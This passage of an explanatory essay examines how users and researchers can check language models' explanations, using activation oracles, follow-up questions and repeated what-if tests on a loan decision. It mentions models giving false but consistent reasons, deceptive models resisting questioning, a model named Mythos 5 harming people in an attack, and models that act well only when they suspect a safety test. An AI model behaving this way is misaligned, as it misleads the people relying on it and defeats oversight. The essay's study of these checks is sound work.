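An oracle's answer is also fluent text from a language model, so it raises the same doubts as the target's own explanation. Its advantage is that researchers can score it against secrets they planted. For now, it is a tool for researchers rather than the nurse, who usually has no access to a model's activations. The descriptions also take a lot of computation, because the software writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

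### What follow-up questions can expose

A user who has only the conversation can still learn something by asking follow-up questions. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to assess an application, and it recommends refusal and gives a missed payment as the reason. She can ask which record shows the missed payment, and may discover that none does. She can ask what the model would recommend if the income were higher, and may notice that the reply contradicts its earlier reasoning. She may also find that she had misunderstood the explanation.

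These questions work less well if the explanation is false but consistent. The model writes each reply based on the conversation so far, so once it has given the missed payment as the reason, it can easily keep doing so. Ten consistent answers in one conversation may be little better evidence than one. Kim and colleagues expect long questioning to be difficult for a deceptive model, because it has to avoid contradicting itself. But if a model lacks information about why it recommended refusal, it has no concealed reason for the questioning to reveal.

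Asking "are you sure?" may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which the confidence a model expressed in writing barely predicted whether its answer was correct, although a simple program could predict this from the model's activations. In the loan-approval experiment, people also readily gave up their own correct judgements after chatting with a fluent assistant.

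The officer can learn more by running a what-if test, as users of TalkToModel could. Because the model's answers vary, she submits the application ten times as it is and ten times without the missed payment. She starts a new conversation each time so that the model can't see its earlier answers. If it recommends refusal nine times for both versions, the missed payment probably made little difference, whatever reason the model gave. If refusals fall from nine to two without the missed payment, she has good evidence that it mattered, though other things may have mattered too.

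But if the model reacted to the applicant's name or the wording of his letter without mentioning it, she might not think to change either. The method is also impractical when a model has worked for hours and affected real people, as Mythos 5 did. AISI had to build a simulation to repeat that attack safely. Several newer models were more likely to suspect a safety test, so their good behaviour in such a rerun may not carry over to real work.
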